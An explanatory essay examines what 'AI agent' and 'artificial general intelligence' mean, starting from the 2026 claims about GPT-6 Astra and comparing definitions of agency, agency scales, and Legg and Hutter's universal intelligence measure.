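# AI Agents and Artificial General Intelligence: What the Terms Mean and Whether Progress on One Is Progress on the Other

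## Two terms in dispute

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that selects actions toward a goal in an environment that its actions affect, such as a program that books a flight through an airline's website. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for machine intelligence that covers a wide range of tasks, most often measured against humans. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Researchers and companies use both terms constantly but have not agreed on a definition of either. The systems that companies now put forward as candidates for AGI are largely the ones they sell as agents.

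On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it promotes for its skill at operating a computer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). But in the same briefing he left it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualifies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had any contractual effect (it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, citing another reporter).

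Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote, without the hedge, "AGI has arrived." He had a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that Huang promised a further 400,000 processors in the same post. He could still be right, but he gave no argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of systems like Astra, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

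AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by an association of researchers in the field, found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. The Next Web, however, reports that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, and gives that definition as systems generally smarter than humans. The AGI Society's reading looks better, because in Constantin's report that wording is the reporter's, not Brockman's, and it doesn't match the Charter either. The Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune (2026) gives a third definition, under which AGI must do "all" economically valuable work as well as or better than humans. These are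 three different standards. For example, a system that answered every question brilliantly but needed a person to direct each step might count as smarter than humans, but it would not be autonomous enough to meet the Charter's definition.

The standards also moved over time. When Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed defining it as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang accepted the definition with a reservation ("you didn't say forever") and put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that his September post did not mention the billion-dollar company. On an earnings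 call shortly before that post, he had described such milestones as "kind of senseless at this point", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*. Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there" in the spring but did not say what the percentage measured, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch, as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes. The executives and their critic largely agree that the word is vague, but Marcus takes this as a reason to withhold the label, while Brockman takes it as a reason to let each person apply it as they see fit.

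### The systems behind the claims

Astra is a language model. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values called weights, which its developers train to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A training algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to give that token a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum over t of −log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

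Predicting the next word draws on grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, although it sounds like a narrow job. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore regards it as unlike any other task, one that makes an unlimited range of further tasks possible. In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so what a user writes affects the output only as part of the network's input.

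Text prediction trains a model toward what people tend to write, which may not be what works. Reinforcement learning adds training on results. The learner takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts how it chooses actions to raise the total reward it can expect. The idea is as old as the field. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls being struck as a student by Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and have a teacher give it rewards and punishments. In rough outline, a language model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the token sequences that scored well more probable. An attempt can be a single answer or a run of several hundred actions with a reward only at the end. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6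 Astra*, lists reinforcement learning alongside pre-training (the text-prediction stage) among the advances behind Astra.

A model of this kind takes in text or images and produces text. To do anything else it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model's output may include a request in a set format, such as a command to open a file or click a point on the screen. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or a limit on time or cost is reached. Much of the harness is conventional programming. One speaker at the World Science Festival said it includes loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and credited it, more than the growth of the models, with most of the progress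 of the last couple of years.

Claims about progress rest mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on it at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, according to Business Standard. This score directly measures how often a particular model, in a particular harness, succeeded on those tasks. Claiming that the model can do office work also requires an argument that the tasks resemble office work and that the answers were not in the model's training data. Claiming that it is generally intelligent requires a further argument. Scores also depend on the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, said that even the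 higher score did not prove AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound in a way the real world is not.

### Where the words came from

"Agent" is the older of the two terms in computing. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces its first indexed use in AI to a 1973 paper by Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger on the actor model, a way of building programs out of independent units. The 1973 paper describes an actor as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". An agent in this sense follows a script, which is close to the opposite of what the word now suggests.

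The term "agent" spread throughout the field in the 1990s, and researchers in each specialism adapted it to their own work. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings tried to clarify it by separating a weak notion of agency, based on autonomy, responsiveness and initiative, from a stronger one that added human-like states such as belief and intention. They warned that without discussion "agent" might become a "noise term". Meanwhile, it became the standard term in reinforcement learning for anything that senses the state of an environment and acts on that environment in pursuit of a goal.

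Language models renewed the dispute over the word "agent". Bent compares two recent papers from a single AI conference, both with "agent" in the title. In one, the agents are several language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while in the other, they learn to play hide-and-seek through reinforcement learning. Bent complains that people who build tests for "agents" each start from their own idea of what an agent is, which makes their results hard to compare. The complaint seems fair, though the example may overstate the problem, since a specialist is unlikely to confuse those two papers. Officials and journalists who read about both are more likely to do so.

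Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Few people took it up. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the phrase to Ben Goertzel as a title for a book of essays on machines that could think broadly. This group used it to distinguish their work from mainstream research, which had retreated to narrow problems after earlier disappointments. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, dates the term's revival to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI adopted it, first as shorthand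 for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass people's, and later for marketing.

The two terms therefore became vague for different reasons. "Agent" has many definitions because each specialism wrote one for its own use. "AGI" began as an aspiration, which researchers could share without agreeing on what would count as achieving it. The lack of an agreed threshold began to matter once companies claimed to have reached AGI.

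### What a definition can do

Marcus could be demanding any of several kinds of definition. The most modest describes usage, as a dictionary does, and is correct if it matches what speakers mean. For AGI, an accurate description would have to list several senses. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use the term for intelligence far beyond the human level, or for something like consciousness. A dictionary entry would record this disagreement without resolving it.

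In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a more ambitious procedure, explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. His example was "fish", which once included whales in everyday speech. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them because a greater number of general truths hold for the remaining animals. Carnap said the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws), and as simple as the other three requirements allow. An explication is a proposal, so critics can show that it serves its purpose badly but not that it is false. An economist studying wages and a safety regulator might reasonably adopt different explications of AGI.

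The requirement of similarity limits this freedom, and Forrester, a consultancy, stretches that limit. Unlike Huang, it published its criteria first, in August 2025, a year before Astra, and in September 2026 it declared on that basis that AGI had arrived. But its first stage of AGI is software that works within a specific domain under close supervision, and an intelligence confined to one domain lacks the breadth that people added the word "general" to describe. Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* had already criticized earlier announcements for depending on a change in what AGI had historically meant. That criticism is strong when a new definition drops something central, but weaker when the old usage was unsettled, as much of it was with AGI.

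A definition can also set a threshold or a scale. Carnap's example of a scale was temperature, which replaced "warm" and "cold" and let people choose whatever cut-off they needed. Anyone who asks whether AGI has arrived is assuming a threshold. Fortune reported Brockman's remark that AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in one big moment, which fits a scale better. Bent proposes both for "agent", with minimum requirements that a system must meet to count as one and five dimensions for grading those that do. AGI poses an extra difficulty because breadth and level of ability can vary independently. A pocket calculator, as Musser notes, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Anyone who wants a single threshold has to decide how much breadth makes up for a lack of ability, and vice versa.

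Finally, a definition may be operational, meaning that it states the test by which people are to decide whether the term applies. In the most famous example, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a questioner, communicating in writing, could tell the machine from a person. Brockman praised this move in the Stratechery interview, but his interviewer took it as obvious that machines had long since learned to talk like people, and proposed that AGI must have some connection to continued learning. The exchange shows a weakness of such tests, which is that they settle a dispute only while people still believe the tests measure what they care about. The AGI Society lists many successors to Turing's test, including Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do, and concludes that none has general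 acceptance.

The exchange of September 2026 conflated several questions. What must a system have to count as an agent, and do a thermostat, a chess program and a chatbot have it? What makes an intelligence general, and how general must it be? Could a system have general intelligence without being an agent, or be a capable agent without general intelligence? Progress on agents might be evidence that the models inside them have general ability, it might be necessary for general ability to develop, or it might help cause AGI if agents come to do the research that produces better models. Which of these connections holds, and on what premises? And how does the choice of definition change a forecast, a law or a contract?

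## What makes a system an agent

The easiest way to compare definitions of "agent" is to apply them all to the same five systems. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and turns on a heater when the reading falls below 20°C. A chess engine takes in the board position, searches through possible moves and replies, and outputs the move with the best score. A chatbot without tools answers a single question. A refund workflow follows steps that a programmer fixed: a language model sorts the incoming email, ordinary code looks up the purchase, the model drafts a reply, and the code sends it. In the fifth system, the same model is instructed to resolve a customer's complaint and has tools for searching orders, paying refunds and sending email. It runs in a loop, choosing which tools to use.

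### Sensing, acting and taking the initiative

The broadest definition comes from a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in 1995 defined an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors, the parts it acts with. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists it alongside six later definitions from computer science. All five cases satisfy it. The thermostat senses with a thermometer and acts with a switch, and the other four take in and produce moves or text. A definition this broad suits a textbook that covers the whole field, but it doesn't show how one system differs from another.

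The weak notion of agency in Wooldridge and Jennings's *Intelligent agents* (1995) is narrower and requires four properties. An autonomous system operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. A reactive system perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time. A pro-active system also takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and a system with social ability interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some communication language.

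The thermostat runs for years without intervention and reacts promptly, but it falls short because it never takes the initiative and has no language. The workflow also runs unattended, but the programmer decided its steps in advance. The chatbot has strong social ability but little pro-activeness, because it does nothing until someone writes to it. The chess engine works toward a win without help, though exchanging moves barely counts as communication. The model with tools qualifies if taking the initiative means choosing the next step unprompted, but not if it means deciding to start, since a user handed it the complaint. People who call such systems agents must be using the first, weaker meaning.

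In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) set out to distinguish software agents from "just any program". They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and does so in a way that affects what it will sense later. The last condition excludes the most systems. The thermostat meets it because warming the room changes its next reading, and the chess engine meets it because its move changes the position it will face next. A payroll program, which Franklin and Graesser discuss, fails it because the cheques it prints don't normally change the hours it reads next month. The refund workflow and the chatbot resemble the payroll program, while the model in a loop receives the result of each tool before it chooses another.

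The words "own" and "environment" in this definition are ambiguous. If a system's agenda is its "own" only when it originates in the system, the thermostat doesn't qualify as an agent, because a person chose 20°C. But then the chess engine and the tool-using model don't qualify either, since people supplied their goals too. "Environment" could include the text a language model is producing. The model reads each token it has produced before it picks the next, so on that reading even the chatbot senses the effects of its actions hundreds of times in a single answer.

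### Explaining a system by its goals

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises three stances that the philosopher Daniel Dennett said people can take to explain and predict what a system does. In the physical stance, they base their predictions on the system's physical properties. In the design stance, they base them on how its makers designed it to work, and in the intentional stance, on beliefs and desires. Roughly, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful one to take toward it.

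The chess engine passes easily. Nobody can trace its calculations by hand, but anyone who plays chess can predict that it will take an undefended queen because it is trying to win. The tool-using model also passes, since its next step is easier to predict from the complaint it has to resolve than from its weights. The chatbot passes too, since "it is trying to answer the question" predicts much of what it does. The workflow is easier to predict from the programmer's flowchart than from a goal. The thermostat barely passes, if at all, because saying that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder takes more words to make the same prediction as saying that the switch closes below 20°C.

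The criterion is hard to turn into a measurement because usefulness depends on what the observer knows and can compute. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg tried in 2018, defining a system as an agent if assuming it has an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does. They give the example of a rock that is optimal for stopping the water in a pipe, but only because it happens to be exactly the right size. The definition also fails for very simple choices, because the description of a single yes or no can't be made any shorter.

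### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

"Discovering Agents" illustrates the idea with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the squares are icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone changes q to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it learns of the change over repeated trials.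 The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the mouse should also switch if the ice became slippery enough to push p below one half.

The formal version separates what happens in one trial (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it eats) from the mechanisms that produce it (p, q and the mouse's decision rule). An experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether the decision rule changes in response. To rule out coincidence, the experimenter also makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. The rule should then stop responding to the cheese, because no choice is better than another. To identify the goal, the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it eats. The mouse should then stop responding to the slipperiness of the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to its goal, the cheese.

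Applied to the thermostat, the test goes as follows.

1. Record the rule, which is "on below 20°C, off otherwise". At 17°C the switch is on and the heater warms the room.
2. Replace the heater with a unit that cools the room when it is on. Leave the thermostat alone and run it for as long as necessary.
3. Record the rule again. At 17°C the switch is still on, the room drops to 16°C, and the switch stays on. The effect of the action has reversed and the rule has not changed, so the thermostat is not an agent.
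4. Repeat the experiment, this time counting the designers as part of the system. If they had known that the unit cools, they would have built a thermostat that turns on above 20°C. This time the rule changes because its consequences did.
5. Disconnect the switch from the unit and tell the designers. Every rule now has the same effect on the room, so whether the unit heats or cools gives them no reason to prefer one rule to another. Their redesign in step 4 was for the sake of the temperature.

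Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. They draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it can no longer adapt. They regard this as a finding, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

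Whether a chess engine passes depends on how it gets the rules. Suppose a tournament announces that the player who is checkmated wins. An engine with the ordinary rules in its code will keep trying to checkmate its opponent until a programmer edits it, so it fails just as the thermostat does, even though it works out the consequences of each move before choosing. If the engine instead reads the rules as an input, the same search produces different moves and the engine passes.

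The verdict on frozen policies is less clear for language models. Humans pass the test reliably, and Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person in plain language that an action now has different consequences. People can tell a language model the same thing. Suppose the refund tool starts charging customers instead of paying them, and its output shows this. A capable model in a loop will probably stop using the tool, even though its weights are frozen. The workflow will keep charging customers until its programmer notices. The chatbot never sees a result, so it could adapt only if the question described the change. But one could also say that the tool-using model hasn't changed its policy and has only applied a fixed policy to new text.

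The test is guaranteed to give a correct result only if agents respond optimally to every change, so a slow or confused agent could fail it. The test can also undercount agents. When a person and a robot share a single goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A team of language models working on one task would presumably be counted as one agent too.

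### Workflows and agents

Companies that build on language models have written their own definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents two of them. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish tasks.

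OpenAI's definition concerns how much work is left for the user. Its phrase "on your behalf" echoes the older legal sense of an agent who acts for a principal. The refund workflow meets this definition if it handles an email from start to finish with nobody watching. Read literally, the definition also covers the thermostat. Anthropic's definition concerns who decides the next step. The workflow doesn't meet it, however well it performs, because the programmer decided the steps before the email arrived.

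A log of what the two systems did may not be enough to tell them apart. On an ordinary day, both might read the email, look up the purchase, pay the refund and write to the customer, in that order. But suppose the lookup finds nothing because the customer gave an old order number. The workflow stops, or sends a reply with a gap in it, unless the programmer wrote a branch for that case. The model can search by email address instead, or write to the customer for the right number. To tell a workflow from an agent, someone therefore has to change the circumstances and see what the system does, as in the heater experiment.

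Many real systems lie in between. Bent reports that the software company LangChain defines an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application", meaning that a large language model decides the order in which the program carries out its steps. The refund workflow would meet this definition to a small degree if it let the model choose between two branches. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has written of a "gray zone" between prompting a model once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. Even specialists use the word differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write of agents that "merely execute predefined workflows", which would not be agents under Anthropic's definition.

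The inconsistency may cause practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users were confused about when they had to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how much it might do. Using "agent" for both fixed routines and systems that improvise may have added to the confusion, though the study did not show this.

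The table shows whether each case counts as an agent under each definition. Most of these results come from applying the definitions, and the people who proposed the definitions might not agree with every result.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chatbot, one answer | Fixed workflow | Model choosing tools in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and acting (Russell and Norvig) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
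| Autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability (Wooldridge and Jennings) | No | Mostly | No | No | Yes, if it need not start the task itself |
| Pursuing an agenda over time (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes, if a supplied goal counts | Yes, if a supplied goal counts | No | No | Yes, if a supplied goal counts |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causal test on the system alone (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Only if it reads the rules as an input | Only if the question describes the change | No | Yes, if adapting to new text counts |
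| Completing tasks independently (OpenAI) | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Model directing its own process (Anthropic) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the tool-using model meets every definition, at least on the readings most favourable to it. This is weaker evidence that it is an agent than it seems, because the companies behind the last two definitions sell such systems. Anthropic's definition mentions language models, which rules out chess engines and self-driving cars regardless of what they do.

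### Whether agency depends on the observer

Several cells in the table contain an "if". Abel and colleagues argue that such conditions are unavoidable, because whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices that the system itself does not determine. They call a set of these choices a reference frame. They start from a four-part definition due largely to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each part requires a choice.

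The boundary between the system and its environment is the most familiar. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world, depending on the activity. With the tool-using model, one can draw the boundary around the model alone or include the harness and the tools. Jiang showed in 2019 that even the best policy for a learning system can differ according to where the boundary lies.

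Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the analysis. Kenton and colleagues concede that if an experimenter leaves a decision out of the model but includes its effects, their test labels those effects as decisions. Suppose someone swaps the heater, waits a year for the manufacturer to deliver a redesigned thermostat, and records only the switch and the temperature. The switch adapts over the year, though it would not within a week, so in the year's data it looks like a decision and the thermostat looks like an agent.

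Goals are hard to use as a test of agency because every system behaves as if it had one. A rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C can be said to have the goal of setting 20°C. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goal from its behaviour, has a precise version of this problem. If the reward is zero for every action in every state, the total reward is zero whatever the system does, so any behaviour is optimal. Observation alone can never rule out that reward function, so researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations, to choose among the possible reward functions.

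Adaptation raises the same issue as the frozen language model. A policy that maps each input to an output can count as adaptive, because its output changes with its input, or as fixed, because the same input always leads to the same output. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Abel and others, under which every policy can count as either, depending on which changes in behaviour the observer treats as meaningful.

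If agency depends on a frame of reference, a measurement of agency is incomplete unless it specifies the frame. Two laboratories that test "the same model" and get different results may not be in conflict if one counted only the weights as the system and the other included a harness. Similarly, a passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both figures are correct.

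The comparison with physics is incomplete, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules. They say that their case is philosophical and that a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof are still to come. They also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which their argument doesn't establish. Some frames can be better than others even though the observer has a choice, and they suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness could help select among them. A frame that includes the thermostat's designers is better for explaining why the device exists, while one that leaves them out is better for predicting what it will do tonight. Once an observer has declared a frame, the heater experiment has a definite result that anyone can check.

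### Agency as a scale

Another response to the "ifs" is to treat agency as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy runs from acting only as the principal (the person or people in charge) dictates to performing all tasks without oversight. They adapted its levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so minor influence over physical objects earns the same grade as total control of a simulation. Goal complexity runs from no goal, through a single goal the system can pursue directly, to goals the system generates itself. Generality runs from a single speciality, such as one game, to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

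They applied the scale to four systems. Two of these, ChatGPT-3.5 used only for conversation and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools, closely match the third and fifth cases. Both models are several generations old.

| Dimension | Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | Model with tools (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2: a person starts each task and checks the output | 3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision |
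| Efficacy | 2: affects the world only through the people who read it | 3: also acts directly through software |
| Goal complexity | 3: responds sensibly to complicated requests | 4: coordinates several objectives over longer sequences |
| Generality | 3: works across several different domains | 3: works across several different domains |

Three grades rise while generality stays the same, which suggests that a system can become more of an agent without becoming more general. The evidence is weak, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The levels are also coarse. The next grade of generality requires success in most domains of human cognition, so a system could improve greatly without reaching it. Finally, the grades are matters of judgment. ChatGPT-3.5 received a 3 for goal complexity, a level that requires breaking a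 complex goal into subgoals, although the accompanying text states that it lacked the reasoning needed to break down sufficiently complex requests.

The other two profiles show how much a system's scores can differ across dimensions. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and for efficacy but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program and the closest of the four to a chess engine, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. Whether the car or the tool-using model is more of an agent overall depends on how much weight each dimension is given, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sensibly don't compute a total.

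Bent sets three minimum requirements that a system must meet before it is graded. It must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, plan over several steps in pursuit of goals that adapt to circumstances, and keep a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. She then grades the system as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions of "agenticness": how flexibly it interacts with its environment, how complex its goals are, how well it stays consistent over time, how much it learns, and how far it works without guidance. She avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical associations.

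Her requirements exclude the thermostat, which has a fixed target and no plan, and she explicitly excludes simple chatbots. A language model with tools is an edge case that may qualify, depending on how its developers built it. But her requirements are hard to apply consistently. She counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, even though it has a single cleaning objective and cannot improve with experience. The chess engine plans much further ahead, yet it seems to fail because winning is a fixed target. In judging edge cases, she also distinguishes real goal-directed behaviour from mere pattern matching but gives no test for telling them apart, though the causal test might provide one.

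Generality is one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions but not one of Bent's five, so whether a more general system is more of an agent depends on whose scale one uses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that not every definition they surveyed mentions generality explicitly. Conversely, "Levels of AGI", a well-known proposal for grading general intelligence, includes its own scale of autonomy.

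### The objection from thermostats

Critics of broad definitions say that a concept of agency that includes thermostats is useless, because if a device with one sensor and one switch is an agent, calling GPT-6 Astra an agent conveys nothing. The obvious reason to exclude thermostats is that they follow simple rules linking conditions to actions and have no internal picture of the world. But that reason would also exclude purely reactive robots. Lassiter and Bent recount that a school of agent research led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks deliberately built such robots, on the view that intelligent behaviour develops through interaction with the world and not through symbolic reasoning.

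Defenders of a scale reply that a concept can apply to everything and still be useful if it applies in different degrees. Every object has mass, for example, but people still want to know how much. Similarly, a thermostat could be an agent to a very small degree and a tool-using model to a much larger one.

We can check this by grading the thermostat on the four-dimensional scale. It gets a 1 for goal complexity, because it has one goal and pursues it directly, and a 1 for generality. It gets a 3 for efficacy, because it has a minor effect on a physical environment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets the same grade. Its autonomy could be graded 1 or 5. Level 1 is for systems that automate a single task and level 5 is for systems that perform all their tasks without oversight, and the thermostat performs its only task unsupervised for years. On efficacy and autonomy, then, the scale doesn't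 reliably place the thermostat below a language model that can search the web and write software.

A better scale might define the grades for efficacy and autonomy by, for instance, the difficulty of the tasks a system performs unsupervised, but that would amount to grading goal complexity again. Treating agency as a matter of degree also still requires a threshold. A benchmark "for agents" needs a rule about which systems may enter, and a company that requires human approval for agents has to know which of its programs count as agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep a threshold themselves, since they hold that an entity without a goal is not an agent, and the example of the rock shows that deciding which entities have no goal takes a lot of judgment.

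The reply does work when the scale includes goal complexity and generality, because the thermostat and the tool-using model differ greatly on those dimensions. They are also the dimensions closest to general intelligence. The top grade for generality requires a system to perform the entire range of human cognitive tasks, which is what many people mean by AGI. Whether rising agency scores show that AGI is approaching therefore depends on which dimensions rose. A gain in generality is progress toward AGI in this sense by definition, but a gain only in autonomy or efficacy needs a separate argument to connect it to AGI.

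## What makes intelligence general

To grade a system on the whole range of human cognitive tasks, an evaluator has to decide which tasks to include, how well the system must do them, and whether excellence at one makes up for failure at another. The evaluator also has to decide whether the system deserves credit for a task it can't do yet but could learn in an hour. Definitions of AGI differ mainly on these points, so the same system can come close to meeting one definition while falling far short of another.

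### Reward across environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and give a formula that expresses it as a single number. They use the reinforcement learning setup, in which the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The environment sets the rewards, so the goal is part of the environment, and testing an agent on a new goal means giving it a new environment.

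In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which wins half the time. If both coins nearly always land heads up, guessing one loses most rounds, but a player who keeps track of the results will learn to guess two.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

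Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- E contains every such environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. There are infinitely many.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will do.
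- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers and produces 58 next. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that choose the simpler explanation.

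Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits. A specialist that gets full reward in the most complex one and nothing elsewhere scores 2^(−20), about one millionth. A generalist that gets half the reward in the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.078. This is why the formula gives Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

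The formula is attractive because it measures breadth without a list of human tasks or any assumption about how the agent works inside. It also ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, one that records which actions led to reward does better, and one that also remembers more of the past or plans a step ahead does better still.

The measure's best-known defect is that no program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score of a real system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents. Researchers can still base practical tests on the idea. The AGI Society lists one by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that automatically generates interactive environments and adapts to agents of different levels and speeds.

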